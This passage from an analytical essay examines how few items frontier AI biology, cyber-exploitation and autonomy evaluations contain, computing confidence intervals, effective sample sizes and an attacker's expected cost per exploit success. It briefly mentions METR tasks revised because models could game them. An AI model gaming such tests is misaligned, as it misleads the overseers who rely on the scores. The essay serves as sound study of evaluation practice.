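| One problem, 1,000 sequences | 1,000 | ±0.20 |
| One problem, 10,000 sequences | 10,000 | ±0.20 |
| Ten problems, 100 sequences each | 1,000 | ±0.07 |

The standard deviation of 0.1 is only an assumption. A single problem cannot supply an estimate of it, however many sequences it contains.

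Anthropic ran the test under five conditions, with different training data and tools, and made eight attempts in each. These 40 attempts produced 40,000 predictions, all about the same 1,000 variants. Mythos 5.1 had the highest score of any model tested in two conditions but fell slightly behind Claude Opus 5 in two others, so the set-up matters. If the ranking of models changes with the training data for one shell, it could easily change for a different shell.

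The automated evidence on CB-2 consists of two problems from one company, both about predicting what a biological sequence does. Like Qiu's coding tasks from a single repository, they cannot show how much results would differ on problems from other sources. Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators. It based its judgement that the model falls short of CB-2 mainly on weaknesses that human testers found.

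### Newer models

Later system cards have not included many more items per category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, also places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and finds that it "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across all biological and chemical tests. The automated tests with only one or two tasks could not rule out a large difference between the two models.

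Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's November card that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have counted as reaching it. The passages Mowshowitz quotes concern exercises with 16 people in each of two scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card treats all three models in the family as High in biology and chemistry. SecureBio tested the strongest, Sol, before release with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The resulting *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes Sol as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks, with record scores on three.

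OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 adds several tests that are closer to real research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its descriptions of three of them:

- Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks a model to develop new methods for prediction problems in five areas of computational biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately.
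- A simulation of laboratory work, by Sequitur Research, asks a model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, with no help once it has started.

Bio-Probe has only 21 results, so luck can greatly affect a model's score. If each hypothesis had an even chance of being right, a model would have to call 15 of 21 correctly to do significantly better than chance in a one-sided 5% test. The seven academics contributed an average of three results each, and results from one laboratory are probably correlated, which would make the effective sample size smaller than 21. A within-laboratory correlation of 0.3 would reduce it to about 13.

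The laboratory simulation has three organisms. If a model succeeded on all three, the one-sided lower bound on its success rate would be 37%, and if it failed on all three, the upper bound would be 63%. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and has set no threshold for it, which is sensible with so few items.

The next table lists the counts. A dash means the figure does not apply or the sources named above do not give it.

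| Test | Distinct items | Categories | Smallest category | Attempts per item | Interval reported | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | – | – | – | – | None by itself |
| LAB-Bench | 2,457 | 8 subsets | 41 | – | – | Part of the evidence on Claude Opus 4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 52 protocols | 3 | – | – | Part of OpenAI's evidence on biology |
| VCT (Mythos 5.1) | 279 to 350, depending on version | None reported | – | Not given | Yes | Well above the expert average |
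| Long-form virology (Mythos 5.1) | 2 | 2 tasks | 1 | Not given | None mentioned | Above the notable mark on both |
| DNA screening evasion (Mythos 5.1) | 10 | 10 pathogens | 1 | Not given | For average scores, not for the one in ten | Below "low concern" |
| RNA design (Mythos 5.1) | 1 | 1 task | 1 | 8 | No, but the chart shows most attempts | Matches top performers |
| Viral shell prediction (Mythos 5.1) | 1 | 1 task | 1 | 8 in each of five conditions | No, but the chart shows the spread | Above the notable mark |
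| Bio-Probe (GPT-6.2) | 21 | 7 academics | – | – | – | Exploratory |
| Laboratory simulation (GPT-6.2) | 3 | 3 organisms | 1 | – | – | Exploratory, no threshold |

The tests with hundreds of items measure knowledge and troubleshooting, where the strongest models are already so far ahead that a smaller sample would be enough. The tests of skills that might separate CB-2 from CB-1 have between one and about two dozen items. None of them has the 29 items needed to rule out a success rate of 10%.

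### Stages with no public items

OpenAI's five stages of creating a biological threat are ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The public items mostly concern background knowledge and ordinary laboratory work. LAB-Bench has no subset for choosing an agent, producing it in quantity, formulating it or releasing it. Some WMDP questions may touch on these subjects, but WMDP scores are not broken down by stage.

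The automated tests of Mythos 5.1 have a similar gap. They cover acquisition, virology knowledge, DNA design and the prediction of what sequences do. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold also includes formulation and dissemination, for which Anthropic relies on expert testers, who examined the whole process. OpenAI has a private set of long-form questions on all five stages, but outsiders have no items from which to judge how well anyone tests the later ones.

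Every stage has to succeed, so a developer could reasonably cite a model's weakness at formulation, for example, as reassurance. But that claim would depend entirely on the category for which readers have the least evidence.

### Would publishing the items be dangerous?

Developers have a good reason to keep these items private. A precise question about a dangerous step reveals that the step matters, and its answer key may reveal how to do it. OpenAI made this argument about an exercise in which two experts tried to get ideas for new threats from GPT-6.2. In the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI withholds the specific findings because publishing them might be harmful "by drawing attention to harmful biological insights".

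Keeping questions secret also protects the test, because a question posted online may end up in the training data of later models, which could then answer it from memory. Anthropic trusts Dyno's two problems partly because the sequences are unpublished.

These are strong arguments against publishing hazardous questions and answers, but much weaker explanations for small categories, since a private set can be large. OpenAI's 350 virology questions were private, and major developers share VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeOverBench. The developers could pool items on the later stages in the same way, with each contributing some and all testing on the full set.

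Secrecy makes items slower and more expensive to write because fewer people can safely work on them, and a small group of authors will tend to write related questions. These are reasons to expect private sets to grow slowly and to report how many independent authors contributed, but they don't make six items any more informative.

Harmless substitutes can solve part of the problem, and developers could publish many more of them. The laboratory simulation uses benign organisms, Dyno's shell belongs to a virus that causes no disease, and WMDP's questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material. But a model may perform differently on the dangerous version, because it refuses or because the work is harder. Confidence intervals don't include this error, so evaluators would still need some private items to check how closely results on the two versions agree.

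The argument for secrecy hardly applies to counts. OpenAI disclosed that Bio-Probe has 21 results from seven academics without revealing any of the results. A developer could likewise publish the number of items in each stage, along with the number of successes, the attempts per item and an exact confidence interval.

The best objection is that such a table might show attackers where a model is most useful. That risk is real if a category is narrow and the model does well in it. With only five broad stages, the table would add little to what developers already publish. According to Anthropic's card, experts found Mythos 5.1 very strong at selecting scenarios and planning logistics, and weak at producing new ideas. For a narrow category, a developer could replace the name with a letter in the public version and give the full version to government testers.

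An entry might read "Category D: 12 items by three authors, one attempt each, none solved, upper bound 22%". It contains no biological details, and it would show readers that the developer has not ruled out a success rate of one in five.

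## Cyber: many tasks overall, few of the rarest kind

Cyber evaluators can find test material more easily than biology evaluators. Public bug trackers list thousands of flaws in real software, and a program can check whether an attack on one of them worked. Several suites therefore have hundreds of tasks, but far fewer of these test the abilities that would make a model most dangerous.

### Two tasks in forty

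*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional hacking competitions. In most tasks, the model has to find and exploit a flaw to recover a secret string. Sixteen tasks concern cryptography, eight web security, six reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), four forensics and four miscellaneous skills. Only two (5%) concern exploitation, which here means taking control of a program or gaining privileges on a machine, and which is the skill closest to the break-ins in developers' thresholds.

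A model that failed both exploitation tasks but solved all the others would score 95%. The one-sided upper bound on its success rate at exploitation tasks would be 78%.

In 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of Cybench's tasks on a single attempt. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Frontier models have since largely solved Cybench, and their scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models from one another. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview had the same problem. Their scores did not reflect Mythos Preview's large advantage at developing exploits.

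### The newer suites

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model must produce a working exploit. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 past flaws in V8 and records how far the model gets, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice. The paper also describes CyberGym, an older suite of 1,507 flaws in which the model only has to cause a crash. Anthropic has retired CyberGym because its models' scores were too close to the maximum.

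Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds two tests of its own. One starts from 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. In the other, OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in fully patched open-source software and develop it as far as possible. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, covers 226 challenges in a suite called FrontierCyber. Britain's AI Security Institute also runs ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a series of steps. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, gives results for one range, Cooling Tower.

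A dash again marks a figure that is missing or does not apply.

| Suite | Distinct tasks | Split | Programs or networks | Attempts per task | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Six types, from 16 tasks down to 2 | – | 1, or best of 3 | None |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | – | 188 | Best of 30 | – |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 520 ordinary programs, 185 V8, 193 kernel | 163 | 1 | None |
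| ExploitBench | 41 | By type of flaw, without the number in each | 1 | Best of 3 | Standard errors across runs, in one chart |
| Firefox 147 | 50 | – | 1 | 5 | None mentioned |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 | By severity of the result | 228 | Not given | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's recent V8 flaws | 20 | – | 1 | – | – |
| FrontierCyber | 226 | By predicted difficulty | – | – | – |
| Cooling Tower | 1 | – | 1 | 10 | – |

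The number of attempts per task, given in the attempts column, affects how to read any score. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt on every task would score about 2% with one attempt, 6% with the best of three and 45% with the best of 30.

#### The kernel results

ExploitGym's results by type of target give a real case of the problem with Models A and B.

| | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | Total (898) |
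|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, defences off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5, defences off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| Mythos Preview, defences on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, defences on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

Mythos Preview solved 37 more tasks overall than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 solved ten more kernel tasks. Wang and colleagues consider solving kernel tasks an especially important sign of advanced ability. No other model solved more than one.

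The kernel gap could be chance. If the two models solved entirely different kernel tasks, they disagreed on 34, and two equally good models would split 34 disagreements at least as unevenly as 22 to 12 about 12% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solved all of Mythos Preview's 12 and ten more, that probability is only 0.2%. A list of which model solved which task would show how many kernel tasks both solved, but the published overlap of 91 exploited targets is for the whole suite.

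With standard defences switched on, as they would be on most real systems, Mythos Preview's kernel successes drop to three of 193 (1.6%, exact interval 0.3% to 4.5%). The true figure may be higher, because Wang and colleagues re-ran only the tasks that a model had already solved with defences off, so a model that had failed a task through bad luck was not tested on it again.

Some of the tasks may also be impossible, since Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every flaw. A failure on an impossible task is no evidence that a model lacks the skill. If only half the tasks in a category were solvable, evaluators would need about 58 failures instead of 29 to rule out a 10% success rate on the solvable ones.

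The results also depend on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues count an exploit only if it uses the flaw they supplied. This rule makes sense for comparing models on the same task, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked. Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets through other flaws, and GPT-5.5 broke into another 90. Including these brings the totals to 226 and 210, which narrows the gap between the models from 37 targets to 16.

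#### Fewer flaws at each step

ExploitBench has a similar problem within each task. Mythos Preview reached the faulty code for all 41 flaws and triggered 37 of them. It gained limited control inside V8's protective sandbox on 35, control beyond the sandbox on 21, and full code execution on 18. Its success rate on the last step is therefore based on 18 successes in 21 flaws, which gives an interval from 64% to 97%. GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox on only two flaws in the main test, so its sample for the last step is two, even though the suite contains 41 flaws. Lee and Brumley call GPT-5.5's furthest result "an existence proof rather than a deployed-rate estimate".

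Lee and Brumley also conclude that the type of flaw largely stops predicting success once a model is as capable as Mythos Preview. The categories are too small to support this. The paper reports category sizes only as numbers of runs, but nine models each made up to three runs at each flaw, so the smallest category, with 102 runs, has between four and six flaws. Another category, flaws in V8's optimising compiler, has between nine and eleven. Mythos Preview fully exploited three of these, and three successes in nine would give an interval from 7% to 70%.

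### Many flaws, few programs

Flaws in the same program are rarely independent items. They share code, defences and debugging tools, so a model that has learned to attack V8 has an advantage on every V8 task. As with the viral shell variants, what counts as an item depends on the claim. For a claim about V8 alone, each flaw can count as an item, and such claims matter because V8 runs in Chrome, Edge and many other products. For a claim about well-protected software in general, each program counts as one item, and V8 is the only program in ExploitBench.

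The next table shows the effective sample size for the broader claim, assuming that the correlation between flaws in the same program is 0.3 and that each program contributes the same number of flaws. The 0.3 is only an illustration. If a few large projects supply most of the flaws, the effective sizes are smaller.

| Tasks | Number | Programs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 188 | 485 |
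| OSS-Fuzz | 830 | 228 | 463 |
| ExploitGym, ordinary programs | 520 | 161 | 312 |
| ExploitGym, kernel | 193 | 1 | 3.3 |
| ExploitGym, V8 | 185 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Firefox 147 | 50 | 1 | 3.2 |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 1 | 3.2 |

The suites with many programs still have large effective sample sizes. Each of the others has an effective sample size of about three, and ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws provide hardly more evidence about other hardened programs than ExploitBench's 41. Evaluators making general claims would learn more from five flaws in each of ten hardened programs than from another hundred in V8.

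The suites also overlap. ExploitGym took most of its ordinary programs from CyberGym, which took its software flaws from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test draws on the same project. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both use V8 flaws from 2024 onwards. Similar results on two of these suites are therefore weaker confirmation than they would be if the suites were independent.

Repeated attempts add another layer of clustering. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench ten times per flaw, five with prompts to keep trying and five without, and it achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs (54%). If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about five points. If repeated runs at one flaw are as strongly correlated as GPT-5's attempts at METR's tasks, the 410 runs carry about as much information as 58 independent ones, and the margin is about 13 points.

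The Firefox test may be even more clustered. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 245 of 250 trials, with five trials for each category of crash. Each trial starts from one category, but the model can look through all the crashes and pick the most promising, so one or two easily exploitable flaws could account for most of the successes. Anthropic does not report how many different flaws the model used. The test also leaves out the browser's process sandbox, so no success on it is a complete browser break-in.

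### When 2% is enough

On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade, control over what the program does next, on 17 of about 830 targets, or 2%. Mythos 5 reached it on 13 and Claude Opus 5 on four. Anthropic describes this as a step up from both models. The lead over Opus 5 is convincing, but the four-target lead over Mythos 5 could be chance. In the best case for Mythos 5.1, it succeeded on all 13 of Mythos 5's targets and four more. When two equally good models differ on four targets, all four differences will favor the same model 12.5% of the time.

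Whether a rate of 2% is reassuring depends on what another attempt costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

Suppose evaluators run a model 100 times on one task at $5 a run, and it succeeds twice. They have spent $500, so the expected cost per success is $250. An attacker with the same 2% chance on each run would have a 64% chance of succeeding within 50 runs and a 95% chance within 149 runs, which would cost $745, an amount many criminals could afford.

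Irregular argues that this measure suits attackers who can target many systems, retry after a failure and expect few consequences. It is much less suited to a spy agency attacking one closely watched network, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route. The price also changes with the attacker's tools, the target's live defences and the cost of running models, which tends to fall.

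#### How uncertain the cost is

An expected cost estimated from one or two successes is very uncertain. Dividing the cost per run by each end of the exact interval for the success rate gives an interval for the expected cost. In the table, every run costs $5 and every observed success rate is 2%.

| Successes | Runs | Expected cost per success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $250 | $47 to $9,900 |
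| 2 | 100 | $250 | $71 to $2,060 |
| 10 | 500 | $250 | $137 to $520 |

These intervals treat the runs as independent attempts at the same task, which is reasonable here because the claim is about that task.

Irregular's published examples probably have the same weakness. On one challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, an expected cost of $224 per success. On a harder one, which involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%, as would two in 48. The interval for the expected cost would run from about $190 to $38,000 with one in 24, and from about $280 to $7,900 with two in 48. The upper figures would deter some attackers who could easily afford $965. Developers should publish the number of successes alongside any expected cost.

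If a model never succeeds, evaluators can't estimate the expected cost of a success, but they can put a lower bound on it. By the rule of three, that bound is about a third of what they spent, provided they made many runs. A developer who spent $10,000 on hundreds of failed runs could say with 95% confidence only that a success would cost more than about $3,300 on average. Irregular recommends reporting how much evaluators spent before giving up, and this bound is a good reason to do so.

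#### When retrying does not help

A 2% average can mean that the model has a small chance of solving every task, or that it reliably solves a few tasks and never solves the rest. Retrying helps only in the first case. OpenAI figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* suggest that the second case is often closer to the truth. On a reverse-engineering benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96%.

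Someone who wants to attack one particular program may therefore gain nothing by running the model again. An attacker who would accept any program can try the next one, and success on 17 of 830 targets may be enough. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by publishing the number of successes for each task as well as the average.

Low rates can also rise quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits on its own, after two successes in several hundred attempts on Firefox 147. Mythos Preview, its successor in the same experiment, succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6's two successes were too few to measure a rate or a cost, but they showed that the ability had begun to appear.

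### Showing that an ability exists, or that it doesn't

One confirmed success is enough to show that a model can break into a particular target, but a threshold may require more. One of the two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical level involves working exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so evaluators also have to count how many different systems the model has broken, and successes on four programs are better evidence than 40 successes on one.

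Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, and so claims that the model lacks the capabilities that define the upper tier. A model reaches the upper tier if it can carry out whole operations by itself, develop new offensive methods and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic writes that it has "yet to see novel offensive capability" but acknowledges that the model is getting closer to the upper tier.

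The four capability evaluations in the card contain about 1,790 tasks, and none is a complete operation. ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the model the flaw, and the Firefox test gives it the crashes. In OSS-Fuzz, the model must find a flaw itself, but the task ends with control of one program. Failures on these tests could show that a model lacks skills it would need for an operation. Mythos 5.1 often succeeded, but its successes don't establish whether it could carry out a complete operation.

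Ranges come closer, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes range tests by the AI Security Institute. According to jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Mythos Preview can therefore finish this range. Ten failures put an upper bound of 26% on another model's success rate, and the difference between three in ten and none in ten is not significant. Each set of ten attempts tests only one network, so its cell size is one as evidence about other networks. Evaluators would need failures on 29 different ranges to rule out a 10% success rate across networks of this kind.

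Even within a single range, the later steps are poorly tested because fewer attempts reach them. If a model has a 70% chance of passing each of the first five steps, on average fewer than two in ten attempts will reach the sixth. Evaluators could start some attempts with the earlier steps already done to test whether the model can complete the rest.

Tests of new methods also go out of date. All 41 ExploitBench flaws were public before Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff in June 2026. According to OpenAI figures reported by noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version with flaws from June to August 2026. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned something about the older ones in training. Either way, evaluators need a steady supply of new flaws, and one program yields a limited number of serious ones in a few months.

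## Autonomy: too few long tasks

Developers also test whether a model could carry out AI research by itself. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Such projects often last weeks or months, so the natural categories for these tests are bands of task length. The longest bands matter most but contain the fewest tasks.

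### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. A task's length is how long a skilled person takes to complete it, not how long the model runs. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody attempts or completes a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

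The study that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks from three sets: HCAST, RE-Bench (research engineering) and a new set of very short software tasks. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

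80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly the values METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The predicted success rate is 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, so a model with a 12-hour horizon is far from reliable on 12-hour tasks.

Because one curve covers every task, results in one band affect the estimates for all the others. The estimates for each band borrow information from the rest, as in partial pooling, but the evaluators fix the curve's shape in advance. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results on longer tasks were unchanged. With no failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper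 and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data for 26 AI models to test the assumption that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. They fitted a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

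For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with METR's. But they see no reason why longer tasks, once someone builds them, should follow the same line. The fewer long tasks a suite has, the more a long horizon estimate depends on assuming that longer tasks will follow it.

### From 14 long tasks to 31

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or models could game the test. METR published the effect on Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models:

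| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5's 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| 95% confidence interval | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Upper end divided by the estimate | 4.4 | 2.3 |

Adding long tasks clearly narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose horizon was near the sparse end of the suite. It helped less with GPT-5, for which the upper end of the interval was about four times the lower end on both suites. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to noise between runs. The change in tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

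The long band is still small by itself. If a model solved 15 of the 31 tasks, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on tasks of eight hours or more would run from about 30% to 67%. The results would show that its true rate was below 50% only if it solved ten tasks or fewer. Both figures assume that the tasks are independent, which probably understates the uncertainty, because the 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. Repeated runs do not make up for the small number of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

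Which tasks belong in the band is uncertain, because 26 of the 31 have estimated rather than measured times. METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task labelled "eight hours" could therefore take two. The longest labels are also the most likely to be too long, because tasks often rank among the longest when their length has been overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, but the analysis is consistent with any reduction from zero to 60%.

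*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results, which widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting the attempts that people failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

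The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because an error that multiplies all of them by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. This is reassuring for forecasting AI progress, but a release decision depends on what one model can do now, so a factor of 2.3 matters a great deal.

#### The argument over 14 tasks

The best-known complaint about small numbers concerns a different part of the original suite. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, objects to drawing large conclusions about AI timelines and the quality of individual models from "just 14 samples". These were the tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. (The original suite happened also to have 14 tasks of eight hours or more.)

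The critique's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it solved no tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Most tasks in that range concerned cyber security, so a developer could have lengthened a model's horizon by training it on hacking competitions.

The complaint about sample size is right, since seven successes in 14 tasks would give an exact confidence interval from 23% to 77%. But the small sample also weakens the example. If half of the 14 tasks were two to four hours long, failing all seven would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 35%. A smooth decline from 60% to 35% would not be surprising, so the run of failures may be partly bad luck, and a smooth curve may be closer to the truth than the raw scores.

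METR did not dispute the basic point. It enlarged its task suite partly in response, and called even the new intervals "still very wide". The March analysis identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of statistical model. The published intervals do include this uncertainty, because METR calculates them by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts. Most of the reasonable alternative analyses in the March post also give estimates inside those intervals.

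Resampling can only draw from the existing tasks, though. If most tasks in the two-to-four-hour band are cyber security tasks, the same will be true of nearly every resample, and the interval can't show how the model would have done on four-hour statistics or database tasks.

### A few research tasks and a five-hour difference

A handful of tasks can still change a model's 50% horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

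Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which has only five tasks, all of them public. Opus 4.5 had already solved one of them every time. On the other four, the two models' success rates were:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving coding problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling law | 25% | 86% |
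| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so that large families don't dominate. This is a sensible correction for related tasks, but it is part of the reason isolated long tasks are very influential. A task in a family of 20 gets a weight of 0.22, while a task on its own, as the RE-Bench tasks appear to be, gets a weight of 1.

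Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. In RE-Bench tasks, a model has to get the best possible result on some measure, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this kind of optimisation. If so, the 12-hour figure overstates its ability on other long tasks, and the seven-hour figure understates its ability at optimisation. One number cannot describe both, because tasks of the same length may need quite different skills. An evaluator who wanted a separate figure for research engineering would have five tasks to base it on.

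*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour time horizon estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally, because the suite has far fewer very long tasks than shorter ones, and the human completion times for the very long tasks are more often guesses. At the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would take nearly 16 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

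### Past the end of the suite

The interval is so lopsided because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. To find where a model's success rate drops below 50%, evaluators need tasks that it mostly fails. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, even the longest tasks are less than twice that length. If the model also solves most of the tasks above 16 hours, many resamples will contain hardly any failures on long tasks, and the fitted horizon can be almost any large number.

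In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR reported that it could not establish an upper bound.

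METR still judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The 2026 suite has no tasks that long, so METR relied on other evidence. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR also had some information from Anthropic and the general trend. This evidence gives good reason to doubt that the model could automate such projects, but it includes only one open-ended task. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

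It is also hard to show that a model completes tasks "reliably". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks. A model would have to solve 299 independent tasks in a band without a failure for us to conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate there was above 99%.

#### The November report

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

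The update can measure a long horizon only as precisely as the number of distinct tasks near and above that length allows. If a model failed all five of five independent tasks in the band above, that would be just enough to show a success rate below 50% there, but if it solved a third of the tasks, evaluators would need about 30. Horizons from the new tasks also aren't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because part of any difference may come from the change in tasks. GPT-5's measured horizon rose 55% when METR changed the suite in January.

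The November report also covers work that a program can't easily mark. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, which research depends on, and designing evaluations is itself part of AI research. But these are only two kinds of task, and collecting more designs from a model would not show how well it could choose a research direction or spot a flawed experiment.

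Collecting more long tasks is slow because people have to do them. METR typically gets about four human attempts per task. For a 30-hour task, four complete attempts take 120 hours of skilled work. The 29 tasks needed to exclude a 10% success rate would take about 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of one person's time, not counting failed attempts or the work of writing the tasks. Month-long tasks of 160 hours would take about 18,600 hours in total. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling at the current rate, the new tasks might be too easy by the time they were ready.

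### What evaluators use instead

Recent decisions have relied less on task suites. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic concluded for two reasons that the model does not cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had not observed a sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

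The evidence behind the two grounds includes weaknesses that staff saw when they compared the model with human researchers, several measures of how much the model speeds up internal work, and CoBench, an internal debugging evaluation. Neither ground is a pass rate. Anthropic also tracks its models on the AECI, a composite capability index, and commissioned outside testing by METR.

METR's own testing for the last three models in the series has also shifted away from tasks:

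| Model | METR's own tests | Main other evidence | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 38 hard software tasks and one open-ended research task | Past trends and a little information from Anthropic | No upper bound from the tasks; probably unable to automate projects of several weeks |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Three tests | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic | Consistent with Anthropic's assessment, according to Anthropic |
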